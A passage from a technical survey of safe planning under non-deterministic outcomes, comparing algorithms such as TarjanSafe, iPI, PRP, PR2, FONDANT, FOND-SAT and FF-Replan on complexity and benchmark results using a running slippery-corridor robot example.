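If the agent only has to stay safe, no path through the solution may enter a fail state, but paths may loop forever. If the agent has to reach a goal, every path must also end at one, unless the solution has loops.

These conditions apply only to states in the solution, so the search can ignore all others. Suppose every state offers ten actions with two outcomes each, and a run lasts ten steps. About ten trillion histories are possible, but any single policy allows only 1,024. Proving that the initial state is unsafe requires one bad outcome for every available action, then one for every action available after that, until all the paths end in fail states. A safe policy or a proof of unsafety can be far smaller than the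 whole graph, though Bonet and Hansen caution that a policy can reach many states and that their number can be hard to estimate.

AO*, the classic search algorithm for AND/OR graphs, looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost. It keeps a partial policy and repeats two steps. It first extends the policy at a state that has no action yet, then works backwards to update the cost estimates of earlier states, switching to another action wherever that now has a lower estimated cost. For states it has not examined, it uses estimates that never exceed the true cost. If an action's cost is too high even by such an estimate, the search can skip everything beyond that action. *Literati* (2026), which applies AO* to decision trees, contrasts this ability to skip with bottom-up methods, which must evaluate every subproblem.

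AO* cannot handle loops, because working backwards requires a last state to start from. LAO*, which Hansen and Zilberstein published in 2001, replaces the single backward sweep with repeated updates that continue until the estimates converge. In a pure avoidance problem, these are estimates of each state's value V, and this kind of search treats every state as safe (V = 0) until it proves otherwise.

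### TarjanSafe: a loop counts as safe

Chaahat Jain and colleagues adapted LAO* to avoidance in 2025, because they wanted to know which of the states that a learned policy visits are safe. A simpler method of theirs, TarjanSafe, worked better. It is a depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before it tries another. Schmalz and Jain describe it as a procedure that calls itself on one state after another:

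1. If the state is a fail state or has the label "unsafe", answer "unsafe". If it has the label "safe", answer "safe".
2. Otherwise, add the state to the current path and try its actions in order.
3. Check the outcomes of the action one by one. An outcome that is already on the current path closes a loop, and the algorithm accepts it for the time being. For any other outcome, go back to step 1.
4. If an outcome is unsafe, give up the action and try the next. If no action is left, label the state "unsafe".
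5. If all the outcomes of an action pass, answer "safe". Make the label permanent only if no loop from here leads back to an earlier state on the path.

The algorithm can accept loops because an agent that loops forever without entering a fail state has stayed safe. The restriction in step 5 is necessary because the answer for a state inside a loop depends on the state where the loop closes, which the algorithm has not finished checking. To recognise when a loop is complete, the algorithm uses a bookkeeping method that Robert Tarjan published in 1972 for finding groups of states that can all reach one another.

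In the best case, TarjanSafe guesses a good action in every state and visits each state of a small safe policy once. But Schmalz and Jain found a family of simple problems on which it is extremely slow. Each problem has a start state, *d* layers of two states each, and a final state, for a total of 2*d* + 2 states. Each state has only one action. From the start and from every layer but the last, the action can lead to either state of the next layer. The last layer leads to the final state, which leads back to the start.

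Every state in this problem lies on a loop through the start, so none of them can get a permanent label until the algorithm has finished with the start. When the search reaches a state again by another route, it therefore explores everything beyond that state again. It has two ways through each layer, so it follows 2ᵈ paths. With thirty layers, that is more than a billion paths through 62 states. The number of actions, *m*, is also 2*d* + 2, so the number of paths is 2^(*m*/2 − 1), which is less than the 2ᵐ in Schmalz and Jain's theorem but still exponential. The problem contains no fail state, so backward propagation would have nothing to mark and would stop at once.

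The corridor also has converging routes, because different patterns of slipping lead to the same lane. TarjanSafe handles it easily because the robot never returns to an earlier column and each state gets its label as soon as the search leaves it. If the robot had to patrol, returning to column 1 whenever it reached column 5, all the states on its route would belong to one long loop. In a longer and wider corridor, the number of paths to check would then double with each additional walk.

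### iPI: repairing a guessed policy

Schmalz and Jain's own algorithm, iPI (improved policy iteration), avoids the repeated work by visiting each state at most once per pass. It starts from a guess in the form of an ordered list of actions for each state, and departs from the first choice only where that choice proves unsafe:

1. Begin a pass at the initial state.
2. In each new state, take the first action on the list and visit its outcomes. A state that the pass has already visited counts as "maybe safe", and the search does not explore it again.
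3. If an outcome is unsafe, move on to the next action. If the list runs out, record the state as unsafe for good.
4. At the end of the pass, if the initial state is unsafe, no safe policy exists. If the pass found no new unsafe states, the actions it settled on form a safe policy. Otherwise, begin another pass and keep the record of unsafe states.

Suppose the list for the corridor puts walking first. From column 1, lane 2, the search follows walks to column 2, lane 2, then column 3, lane 2, then column 4, lane 1, where a slip ends in the stairwell. The robot has no other action in column 4, lane 1, so the search records it as unsafe, and then column 3, lane 2 for the same reason. Back in column 2, the search can try stepping in. By the end of the first pass it has also recorded column 3, lane 1. The second pass finds no new unsafe states, and the resulting policy is again to step in until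 lane 4. Neither pass examines more than 20 states, and adding thirty lamps that never change would not raise that number.

A single pass is not always enough. Suppose the only action in state A leads either to state B or to a fail state, and the only action in B leads back to A. The search enters A first, continues to B, finds A already visited, and returns "maybe safe" for B. It then reaches the fail state and records A as unsafe, so the result for B is out of date. If the initial state has another action that leads to B, the pass wrongly accepts that action. The next pass corrects this because A is already recorded as unsafe.

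One pass of iPI, like backward propagation, takes time proportional to at most *b* × *m*, where *b* is the number of outcomes per action and *m* is the number of state-action pairs. Each pass except the last records at least one more unsafe state, so with *n* states there are at most about *n* passes. The total running time is therefore at most a constant times *b* × *m* × *n*, written O(*bmn*). For the problem with thirty layers, *b* × *m* × *n* is 7,688, but iPI needs only one pass.

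| | Best case, if a safe policy exists | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Backward propagation | number of fail states | *b* × *m* |
| TarjanSafe | states that the smallest safe policy reaches | exponential in *m* |
| iPI | states that the smallest safe policy reaches | *b* × *m* × *n* |

All three worst cases are measured in the number of states and actions, and the number of states can itself be exponential in the size of the problem description. EXPTIME-hardness therefore still applies to iPI, but iPI avoids the second exponential that TarjanSafe can add.

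### How fast the two algorithms are

Schmalz and Jain compared iPI with TarjanSafe on states that trained neural-network policies can reach. For each state, the algorithms had to decide whether a safe policy exists from there. Each run had 15 minutes and 12 gigabytes of memory. The older benchmarks, from earlier work by Jain and colleagues, included versions of two standard planning domains with uncertain outcomes, blocksworld (stacking blocks) and transport, and several problems in which a truck carries packages along a line. They also included three control problems: a bouncing ball, a car that follows another, and an inverted pendulum. The control problems are deterministic, so their results don't show how the algorithms handle uncertain outcomes.

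On these benchmarks the two algorithms performed about equally, and iPI decided almost all states within a second. Some of the problems were large, with 80 whole-number variables with values up to 70, allowing more than 10¹⁴⁷ combinations. They had exponentially many fail states, far too many for backward propagation to list.

Schmalz and Jain then designed a problem, named after the mobile game Flappy Bird, to expose TarjanSafe's weakness. At each step, a bird moves up or down and may or may not also move right. It must avoid fixed obstacles, and when it reaches the right-hand side it starts again on the left. A safe policy therefore keeps it flying round forever, along routes that repeatedly split and rejoin, as in the layered problem. On safe states, iPI's advantage grew exponentially. On unsafe states there was no significant difference, because a search can prove a state unsafe without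 following every path.

The order of the actions mattered little. Schmalz and Jain tried the order in the problem file, a random order, and one that put the neural network's choice first. The file's order was fastest, but only because the other two took extra time to compute. All three soon led to a safe policy where one existed, which suggests that these problems have many safe policies and that finding one is easy.

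### Planning for good luck, then patching the gaps

Most planners for non-deterministic actions look for a policy that reaches a goal, and they can treat fail states as dead ends. One successful approach begins by ignoring the danger. PRP, the planner that Muise, McIlraith and Beck, in *Improved Non-deterministic Planning by Exploiting State Relevance* (2012), introduced, works as follows:

1. Replace each action with several deterministic actions, one for each outcome. This is a determinization.
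2. Have an ordinary planner find a plan, as if the agent could choose the outcomes. The plan is a weak policy, which works if the agent is lucky.
3. Go back through the plan from the goal and keep, for each action, only the facts that the rest of the plan relies on.
4. Find a state that the policy can reach through a less fortunate outcome and for which it has no action yet. Plan from there, trying first to get back to the existing plan by a short detour, and add the new actions to the policy.
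5. Repeat step 4 until the policy covers every outcome or the planner meets a dead end.

Step 3 lets one rule cover many states. In the corridor, the rule "in column 4, lane 2, walk" applies whatever state the lamps are in. Muise and colleagues tested the effect on 150 blocksworld problems in which every action also switched up to five irrelevant facts on or off at random. Twenty of the problems were too large for PRP to read in. It solved the other 130 when it could use partial descriptions like the one in the corridor rule, but only 85 when it had to use complete states.

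When PRP meets a dead end, it looks for the cause by removing facts from the state description one at a time, as long as the remaining facts still rule out the goal. To test this quickly, it uses a simplified problem in which actions never make a fact false. If the goal is unreachable there, it is also unreachable in the real problem. Suppose the robot has slipped into the stairwell with thirty lamps in some particular pattern. PRP can remove the lamp pattern and the column, because no action is possible in lane 0 whatever their values. The remaining condition, "in lane 0", covers all of the more than five billion fail states.

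PRP then works out which actions could bring about this condition and forbids them. In the corridor, it forbids walking from lane 1. PRP discards the policy and starts again with the new rule. The robot now has no permitted action in column 4, lane 1, so this state also becomes a dead end, and PRP forbids the walk that leads there. PRP works backwards from dead ends, as backward propagation does, but only from those the search has met, and it often rules out a large group of states at once.

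The method helps most when attractive routes can lead to dead ends. In the triangle tireworld, a standard test problem, a car crosses a triangular road network and may get a flat tyre on any stretch. Only some places have a spare. The direct road to the goal has too few spares, while a long detour has one wherever the car might need it. A flat tyre in a place without a spare is a dead end, regardless of which other places have spares. On a map with 15 places, a single rule stating this replaces 16,384 separate rules, one for each combination of spares in the other 14 places. PRP solved a problem of size 35 in under half an hour, while the previous record was size 17.

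Some dead ends have no such short explanation. Muise and colleagues acknowledge that the generalised condition may be the entire state, in which case generalising saves nothing. A determinization can also hide dead ends, as Hofmann and Geffner (2024) stress in *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains*. In column 4, lane 1, for example, the determinization lets the robot choose not to slip, so it walks to the goal. PRP detects the dead end only after it has forbidden that walk.

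### How much of the benchmarks the planners solve

Muise, McIlraith and Beck (2023), in *PRP Rebooted*, present a successor, PR2, which keeps the cycle of planning, patching and forbidding but responds to dead ends sooner. Before it accepts a lucky plan, it checks whether any single unlucky outcome in the plan leads straight to a dead end. While searching, it penalizes actions that its rules might forbid later. When it finds a dead end, it immediately abandons the parts of the search that depend on it.

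The evaluation covered 800 problems from 18 domains, with a limit of one hour and four gigabytes of memory per problem. Because the domains differ greatly in size, each contributes at most one point to a planner's total. The table compares PR2 with PRP and with Paladinus, a depth-first planner, on five of the domains.

| Domain (number of problems) | PR2 | PRP | Paladinus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults (190) | 100% | 100% | 12% |
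| Triangle tireworld (40) | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Blocksworld, larger version (50) | 82% | 84% | 36% |
| Islands (60) | 100% | 52% | 100% |
| Miner (51) | 100% | 25% | 100% |
| Points from all 18 domains | 17.75 | 13.65 | 11.34 |

MyND, a planner based on LAO*, scored 10.33. PRP solved five problems that PR2 did not. Much of PR2's lead comes from its early reactions to danger. Removing the penalty lowered PR2's total by 2.84 points, and removing the check on lucky plans lowered it by 1.57. With either one removed, PR2 solved less than a third of the triangle tireworld problems.

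Pereira, Pereira and colleagues (2022) introduced Paladinus in *Iterative Depth-First Search for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning*. They object that a planner such as PRP ignores unlucky outcomes when it makes its plans, so it may put a lot of work into a policy before finding that the policy can't be completed. Paladinus adds an action to the policy only after it has dealt with all of that action's outcomes. It searches to a limited depth and raises the limit whenever the search fails. The results for islands and miner support the objection to PRP, but PR2 solves both domains completely, so the problem seems to be that PRP recognises danger too late, not that it plans for good luck first.

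Other approaches have since narrowed the gap. *Policy-Space Search* (2024) improves a planner that searches among whole policies. The improved planner discards any policy equivalent to one it has already considered, which makes it competitive with established planners. In September 2026, *FONDANT*, which stores sets of states in compressed form, solved at least as many problems as PR2 in each of eight domains where strong policies exist. It was slower than PR2 on small and medium problems but faster on large ones.

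Hofmann and Geffner's program learns general rules for a domain from small examples, instead of planning for each problem separately. It also learns a description of the domain's dead ends. The agent takes an action if at least one outcome follows a rule and no outcome fits the description. For corridors like the robot's, of any length, the unsafe states in the narrow part are those where the lane number is no greater than the number of walks left. The learned rules aren't guaranteed to be right for larger problems, but they are readable enough that Hofmann and Geffner could prove some of them correct.

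Hofmann and Geffner's theory also explains how the planners that scale best can rely on repeated calls to an ordinary deterministic planner, although planning with uncertain outcomes is in a higher complexity class. They prove that, for a whole class of problems, a general policy for the deterministic versions also solves the originals if it avoids their dead ends. If there are no dead ends, an agent can always follow the shortest plan from its current state that would work with lucky outcomes, and under fairness it eventually reaches the goal. Most of the extra difficulty must therefore lie in recognising states from which the agent can no longer reach the goal, which is what a safety constraint requires.

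Nobody seems to have tested PR2 on Schmalz and Jain's benchmarks. Their translation from avoidance to goal-reaching would make such a test possible in principle, but the benchmarks and the planner use different input formats, and converting one to the other is still a research problem.

### Whether the worst case matters in practice

PR2 solves nearly all of the problems in the standard collection, and iPI usually needs less than a second on problems whose fail states wouldn't fit in any computer's memory. Someone who builds planners may conclude from results like these that the theorems hardly matter, since the slow cases may be ones nobody would ever pose.

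The number of states or fail states is a poor guide to difficulty, but Schmalz and Jain attribute their fast results to two features of the problems. From a safe state, the search often found a loop that avoided the fail states, and it could stop there. From an unsafe state, it did not have to look far ahead to prove the danger. A problem with neither feature remains hard for this kind of search. For example, in the earlier problem of the robot that has to set twenty switches to match twenty unreliable lamps, every successful policy reaches more than a million states, or more than a trillion with forty lamps. iPI must visit them all even if its first guess is right everywhere.

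A planner's success on one set of problems is also weak evidence that it will succeed on another. PRP was the leading planner for years and had solved every problem in many of the older domains. When other researchers published new domains, it solved 52 per cent of the problems in islands, 25 per cent in miner, and 9 and 28 per cent in two new versions of the tireworld. As Muise and colleagues point out, new domains often appear with a new planner that does well on them, so they are not a fair sample either. PR2's high total comes from domains that already existed when its designers were building it.

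The theorems also rule out a guarantee that the planner will always answer in time. Any real planner therefore needs a time limit, and a search that reaches it has not shown whether the initial state is safe. The robot should then stay where it is if it can, but if it is already moving along the stairwell, it needs a fallback that somebody has checked in advance.

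## Representing large sets of states compactly

In the problem with twenty lamps and twenty switches, iPI has to visit more than a million states one by one, yet the short phrase "each switch matches its lamp" describes all the goal states. A planner can use the description of a set of states to derive a description of the states one step earlier, without listing the members of either set. PRP does this on a small scale, since one of its rules can cover every pattern of lamps. Other planners describe the whole unsafe region, or all the states from which a strong policy exists.

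Planning remains EXPTIME-hard however sets of states are described, because the hardness proof applies to every algorithm. With *n* facts there are 2^(2ⁿ) sets of states, but *m* bits can distinguish only 2ᵐ of them, so most sets need about 2ⁿ bits in any format, or about a billion bits for thirty facts. Even if every description stays short, the planner may need exponentially many steps, as it does for the binary counter. A compact format helps only if the sets that come up during planning have regularities that let the format describe them briefly.

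### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram (BDD) describes a set of states as a flow chart. Each node asks whether one fact is true and has two arrows, one for yes and one for no. For any given state, the arrows lead to an endpoint marked 1 if the state belongs to the set and 0 if it doesn't. Every path asks its questions in the same order. Jensen and Veloso (2011), in *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains*, describe two rules that shrink the chart:

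- If two nodes ask about the same fact and their arrows lead to the same places, merge them.
- If both arrows of a node lead to the same place, remove the node.

The second rule removes the corridor's thirty lamps from the diagram, because they don't affect where the robot is safe. For a given order of questions, each set has exactly one fully reduced diagram, so the planner can easily check whether a set has stopped changing. Combining two diagrams with "and" or "or" takes time at most proportional to the product of their sizes.

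Schmalz and Jain give the formula for one backward step. Let *U* be the unsafe states found so far, *v* the facts before an action and *v′* the facts after it. If action *a* has precondition *g* and outcomes *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, it can lead into *U* from the states that satisfy

Preₐ(*v*) = *g*(*v*) ∧ ∃*v′* [ *U*(*v′*) ∧ (*u*₁(*v*, *v′*) ∨ … ∨ *u*ₙ(*v*, *v′*)) ]

A state is added to *U* if, for every action, either *g* is false or Preₐ is true. The pseudocode in the appendix omits the case where *g* is false, so as printed it would mark only states where every action is available. As in ordinary backward propagation, a state where the agent may stop needs an action that changes nothing.

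In the corridor, *U* starts as "lane 0". The first step adds "lane 1 and column 3 or 4", the second adds "lane 2 and column 3", and the third adds nothing. Six yes/no facts can encode the column and lane, so the diagram never needs more than about thirty nodes. With thirty lamps, the diagram represents 8.6 billion states.

The planner MBP, which Pistore and Roveri developed with two colleagues, uses such steps to find weak, strong and strong cyclic policies. The technique comes from symbolic model checking, a method for verifying finite systems. According to *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (2011), BDDs made this method routine in the design of logic circuits. MBP also stores its policies as BDDs, so a policy that covers millions of states can still be small.

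The size of a diagram depends heavily on the order of its questions. Take the set "each switch matches its lamp" for twenty pairs. If the question about each switch comes right after the one about its lamp, the diagram needs 60 nodes. If all the lamp questions come first, it needs 3,145,725, because it must distinguish every lamp pattern. With the first order, the diagrams also stay small throughout a backward search from this set. After *k* steps, the search has reached the states where at most *k* switches are wrong, and no such set needs more than 630 nodes. Jensen and Veloso recommend placing related facts close together, because finding the best order is itself intractable. For some sets, such as those describing the multiplication of binary numbers, the diagrams grow exponentially in every order.

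Geffner and Geffner (2018), in *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT*, tested another BDD planner, Gamer, against three planners that don't use BDDs. In one domain, the agent crosses a row of rooms whose doors open and close unpredictably. The number of door patterns grows exponentially with the number of rooms, but the structure repeats from room to room. Gamer solved all 15 problems in about four seconds each, and none of the others solved them all. But it ran out of memory on all the larger blocksworld and triangle tireworld problems, although it had 10 gigabytes and the others had four.

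BDDs also failed on Schmalz and Jain's safety benchmarks. They could represent the initial fail condition compactly, but after a few backward steps the diagrams grew until the program ran out of memory. Schmalz and Jain conclude that propagating unsafe states seems fundamentally unsuitable for these problems. They don't report which variable orders they tried, so a better order might have postponed the failure. But there is reason to expect such growth, because each backward step combines the conditions of all the actions and outcomes, which can link variables that were independent in the fail condition. The diagrams also have to include unsafe states that the agent could never reach, which iPI never processes.

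### Antichains

*FONDANT* uses a format for problems in which additional true facts never prevent a solution. A state is the set of facts that are true in it, and preconditions and goals can require facts to be true but not false. If state *s′* contains all the facts of state *s* and some others, every action available in *s* is also available in *s′*, and each outcome leaves true every fact it would have left true from *s*. So if a strong policy exists from *s*, one also exists from *s′*.

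The planner can thus describe the region by its minimal sets of facts, and a state belongs to the region if it contains one of them. None of the minimal sets contains another, so they form an antichain.

A prohibition breaks the rule that extra facts never hurt, since adding "in lane 0" to a safe state produces a fail state. To express "never *p*", a modeller can introduce a new fact, "ok", which is true as long as *p* has never been true:

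- "Ok" is true at the start if *p* is false at the start.
- Every outcome that makes *p* true also makes "ok" false.
- No outcome makes "ok" true again.
- The goal now includes "ok".

Having "ok" can only help the agent, so the region is again closed under adding facts. If some action requires *p* to be false when it is taken, the modeller adds another fact, "not *p*", which is true exactly when *p* is false. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) shows that a wide range of rules about the past, including "never *p*", translate into ordinary planning problems with only polynomial growth in size.

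Some prohibitions forbid a combination of facts, such as *q* and *r* both being true. The modeller can then give every action two versions, one that requires "not *q*" and one that requires "not *r*", and add a final "finish" action with the same two versions. The agent can act only if at least one of the two facts is false. Each additional prohibition of this kind multiplies the number of versions.

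FONDANT works backwards from the goal, which in the corridor is {column 5, ok}. For each outcome *k* of an action, it picks a set *b*ₖ from the antichain for that outcome to achieve. It then calculates which facts have to be true beforehand:

*x* = pre ∪ (*b*₁ \ add₁) ∪ … ∪ (*b*ₖ \ addₖ)

Here "pre" is the action's precondition, addₖ contains the facts that outcome *k* makes true, and the backslash removes those facts from *b*ₖ. The choice is valid only if no outcome makes a fact in its own *b*ₖ false.

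For a walk from column 4, lane 2, both outcomes can achieve the goal set, so *x* is {column 4, lane 2, ok}. For a walk from lane 1, a slip makes "ok" false, so the planner adds nothing. It also discards sets such as {column 3, lane 2, lane 3}, because it has already computed which facts can't be true together. Fourteen sets are enough to describe all the safe states, and with thirty lamps they represent about 18 billion states.

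Each set also provides an instruction ⟨*x*, *a*, *r*⟩ to take action *a* if all the facts in *x* are true. The rank *r* is the round in which the planner found *x*. If several instructions apply, the agent follows one with the lowest rank. Every outcome then leads to a state with a lower-ranked instruction, so the agent reaches the goal within *r* steps. Without ranks, the agent might alternate forever between two instructions that are each reasonable on their own.

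The planner stops as soon as the initial state contains one of its sets. If it runs out of candidates first, the finished antichain proves that no strong policy exists.

### How FONDANT performs

FONDANT's developers tested it on 222 problems from eight domains, with a limit of 30 minutes and 16 gigabytes per problem. Of these problems, 213 have a strong policy. The table compares FONDANT with PR2 and with FOND-SAT, Geffner and Geffner's planner. The average times cover only the problems that both FONDANT and PR2 solved.

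| Domain (problems with a strong policy) | FONDANT solved | PR2 solved | FOND-SAT solved | FONDANT average | PR2 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors (15) | 15 | 14 | 15 | 0.19 s | 52.3 s |
| Elevators (9) | 9 | 9 | 7 | 0.20 s | 0.12 s |
| Islands (60) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0.21 s | 0.14 s |
| Miner (51) | 51 | 51 | 51 | 0.41 s | 0.20 s |
| Tireworld (12) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0.18 s | 0.12 s |
| Tireworld, spiky version (11) | 11 | 11 | 10 | 0.19 s | 0.13 s |
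| Triangle tireworld (40) | 40 | 32 | 2 | 0.80 s | 129.6 s |
| Zenotravel (15) | 15 | 15 | 5 | 2.32 s | 1.05 s |
| All (213) | 213 | 204 | 162 | 0.50 s | 24.1 s |

FONDANT was slower than PR2 in six of the eight domains, usually by a fraction of a second, mainly because it spends a fixed amount of time working out which facts exclude each other. Nine problems have no strong policy, and FONDANT proved this for each in under four seconds. PR2 produced no valid proof for any of the nine, and FOND-SAT ran out of time on all of them.

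To make these tests possible, the developers had to alter two domains, zenotravel and the basic tireworld, by removing outcomes in which an attempt simply fails, such as a tyre change that doesn't work. With those outcomes included, none of the zenotravel problems and only three of the fifteen tireworld problems have a strong policy. The results therefore don't show how well the planner handles actions that may need repeating.

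Antichains stay small if there are few minimal ways to win. They suit the triangle tireworld because an extra spare tyre never turns a winning state into a losing one. Unlike a BDD's size, an antichain's size doesn't depend on the order of the variables. Suppose the agent wins if it has both the key and the code for at least one of thirty locks. The antichain has thirty sets, one for each lock. A BDD needs about 60 nodes if it tests each lock's key and code together, but more than two billion if it tests all the keys first.

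The twenty lamps and switches instead make the antichain large. "Lamp on" and "lamp off" have to be separate facts, so no lamp pattern contains another, and the antichain needs at least one set for each of the 1,048,576 patterns. In the worst case, an antichain over thirty facts has about 155 million sets.

FONDANT always plans for a goal. Schmalz and Jain's artificial goal would not let it solve pure avoidance problems, because that goal works only under fairness, which a strong policy can't rely on. Antichains can also describe the safe region of a game without a goal, however. *Synthesis from LTL Specifications with Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2012) repeatedly shrinks a set of candidate states, as in the simpler method for finding safe states, and stores only the maximal elements because its sets are closed in the other direction. *Antichains for Concurrent Parameterized Games* (2026) applies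 the same idea to another class of games.

### Searching for a small controller

FOND-SAT doesn't describe a region of states. It searches for a controller with at most *k* nodes, each of which specifies an action and, for every outcome of that action, the node to go to next. The agent only has to remember its current node. FOND-SAT writes the requirements as one large logical formula and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true/false values that satisfy such a formula. The formula's variables represent statements of five kinds:

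- Fact *p* is true at node *n*.
- The agent takes a certain action at node *n*.
- A certain outcome at node *n* leads to node *n′*.
- The agent can reach node *n* from the start.
- The agent can get from node *n* to the goal in at most *j* steps.

For a strong policy, a node is within *j* + 1 steps of the goal only if the next node is within *j* steps for every outcome. For a strong cyclic policy, this only has to hold for at least one outcome. The planner starts with *k* = 2 nodes and adds one each time the solver finds no solution.

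The formula grows with the number of facts and with the square of *k*, but not with the number of states. In the corridor, eleven nodes are enough, with or without the lamps. Geffner and Geffner describe a car on a single road with a spare tyre at every stop. The car may leave behind any combination of used and unused spares, so the number of possible states grows exponentially with the length of the road. The controller needs only about two nodes per stop, because the spares behind the car no longer matter.

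A controller has to be large if the agent needs to remember a lot. After the twentieth lamp, two different patterns can't share a node, because the robot would set the switches the same way for both. The controller therefore needs over a million nodes, and FOND-SAT struggles with more than about thirty. Limiting *k* also makes it impractical to prove that no policy exists, because the planner would have to increase *k* until it reaches the number of states plus one.

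The solver considers all outcomes together, which helps when a problem has many plans that work only with luck. In the islands domain, the agent can risk drowning by swimming to the other island, or clear animals off a bridge and cross safely. PRP may consider many plans in which the agent moves some animals and then swims anyway. FOND-SAT solved 96 per cent of the larger islands problems, and PRP solved 26 per cent.

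### Best-effort policies

If no strong policy exists, FONDANT looks for a best-effort policy. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) defines a policy as best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. Policy A strictly dominates policy B if A reaches the goal against every strategy of the imaginary opponent that B does, and against at least one more.

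A best-effort policy always exists, and if there are strong policies, they are exactly the best-effort ones. To construct one, the planner computes a strong policy and a weak policy, each for as many states as possible, and combines them:

- Where the strong policy applies, follow it.
- Where only the weak policy applies, follow that.
- Elsewhere, take any available action.

If the agent happens to reach a state with a strong policy, it can follow that policy and be certain to reach the goal. De Giacomo and colleagues give the example of a robot that builds an arch from blocks while a person may remove them. No strong policy exists, but the robot can keep building and finish if the person lets it.

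Finding such a policy is EXPTIME-complete in the size of the domain, as is strong planning. *Best-Effort Synthesis* (2021) proves a similar equivalence in complexity for a more general problem. In practice, De Giacomo and colleagues' BDD-based planner, BeSyftP, took only 10 to 15 per cent longer than a version that computed the weak policy alone.

FONDANT's developers compared the two planners on 47 problems published with BeSyftP. FONDANT solved 46 and BeSyftP solved 34. On the problems both solved, FONDANT averaged 0.3 seconds and BeSyftP averaged 75, although BeSyftP was faster on seven small ones. These results favour antichains over BDDs, but the planners differ in other ways, since BeSyftP also accepts LTLf rules as goals. Of the 46 problems that FONDANT solved, 36 had a strong policy, eight had only a weak one and two had neither.

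A best-effort policy doesn't guarantee safety. Suppose the robot could stand still in column 3, lane 2. Waiting there forever would be safe but would never reach the goal. Walking on succeeds if the robot slips at most once, so it strictly dominates waiting, and every best-effort policy eventually makes the robot walk. Adding "never in lane 0" to the goal doesn't change this, because falling and waiting forever then both count as failing to reach the goal.

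The definition also ignores probabilities, so a route that fails once in a million runs and one that succeeds once in a million can both be best-effort. This is because some strategy of the opponent makes the first route fail and lets the second succeed.

A planner can combine best effort with safety by first finding the unsafe region and deleting every action that might lead there. It then computes a best-effort policy from the remaining actions. In column 3, lane 2, the robot would wait.

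## Planning for only some of the outcomes

A planner whose guarantee covers every possible outcome must consider outcomes that may almost never occur. If the robot rarely slips twice on one trip, most slip patterns matter little in practice, and a planner that ignores them has far less to compute. The guarantees it loses depend on which outcomes it ignores, and on whether it ignores them only when planning for the goal or also when checking for danger.

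### Replanning after a surprise

The simplest approach is to plan as if nothing could go wrong and replan when something does. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a planner that works this way. It converts the problem once into a deterministic one, where each action has only one possible outcome, and passes it to FF, a fast planner for such problems. The agent follows FF's plan until it reaches a state the plan didn't predict, and FF then makes a new plan from there.

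FF-Replan has two versions. The first keeps only the most likely outcome of each action. The second, like PRP, turns each outcome into a separate action, so FF can use whichever outcome suits its plan.

In 2004, the first version won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition against planners designed for MDPs. Each planner had 15 minutes to attempt each problem 30 times. The table shows how many attempts succeeded on five of the problems. Yoon and colleagues ran the second version after the competition.

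| Problem | Most likely outcome | Every outcome | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, a large problem | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Air travel with steps that usually fail | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Car with two routes, one without spare tyres | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi with risky double moves | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Blocks that may explode | 3 | 5 | 0 |

In the air travel problem, the most likely outcome of the final step of each action is that nothing happens, so the first version gave FF a problem with no solution. On the 2006 competition problems, the second version had a higher success rate than the official winner in eight of nine domains.

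Yoon and colleagues attribute these results mainly to the speed of deterministic planners, and admit that most of the competition problems didn't test the full difficulty of planning with probabilities. In blocksworld, for example, a robot that drops a block can pick it up again. The method did badly on the car problem because a flat tyre on the wrong route is irreversible, and nothing led FF to choose the other route. It beat the other planners on the exploding blocks only because they all failed completely.

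Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out when ignoring probabilities in this way leads to worse results. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), a summary of their argument, lists three conditions. There must be more than one path to the goal, the agent's choices must affect which path it takes, and there must be a dead end that the agent can avoid without giving up on the goal. In their smallest example, someone is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Calling for help is certain to work, while climbing down ends in a fatal fall 40 per cent of the time. A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome chooses climbing because that plan is shorter.

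The corridor meets all three conditions. In both versions of FF-Replan, the shortest plan is to walk four times, since stepping in only adds actions. If the robot slips on its first walk, it replans from column 2, lane 1, and plans to walk three more times along the edge of the stairwell. The robot therefore falls whenever it slips twice. If each walk slips with probability 0.1, it falls in about 5 per cent of runs, although it could have avoided every fall by stepping in two or three times.

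Little and Thiebaux also considered a version that gives each outcome of probability *p* a cost of −log *p*, so that the lowest-cost plan is the one most likely to go exactly as predicted. This solves the roof problem but doesn't help in the corridor. Stepping in always works, so its cost is zero, and every plan needs four walks without a slip. A plan that steps in first therefore has the same cost as one that doesn't. The two plans differ only in what happens to the robot after a slip, which the cost doesn't reflect.

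When FF-Replan treats every outcome as a separate action, the agent takes an action only if some sequence of lucky outcomes would then lead to the goal. In general, this does not guarantee that the agent reaches the goal or avoids fail states.

### Proposing plans with one outcome, checking them with all

*Safe-Planner* (Mokhtari, Sathya and colleagues, 2021) keeps the fast deterministic planner but does all the replanning before the agent acts. It creates one deterministic version of the problem for each way of choosing a single outcome per action type. It tries these versions in order, for example starting with the outcomes that change the most facts. The corridor has two such versions, one in which walking never leads to a slip and one in which it always does.

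Safe-Planner then builds a policy in a loop:

1. Find a state that the policy can reach but for which it has no action, and ask a deterministic planner for a plan from there.
2. Check each action in the plan against all of its real outcomes. If one of them is a known dead end, keep the plan up to that point, forbid the action in that state, and plan again from there.
3. If no plan exists, record the state as a dead end and remove from the policy every action that might lead to it. The states where the agent would have taken those actions now need new plans.
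4. Stop when every reachable state has an action or is a goal, or when no plan is left for the initial state.

Safe-Planner forbids an action without changing the deterministic planner's code. It adds a fact such as "walking is disallowed" to the state and makes the fact's absence a precondition of walking. Every action deletes the fact, so the ban applies only to the first step of the new plan.

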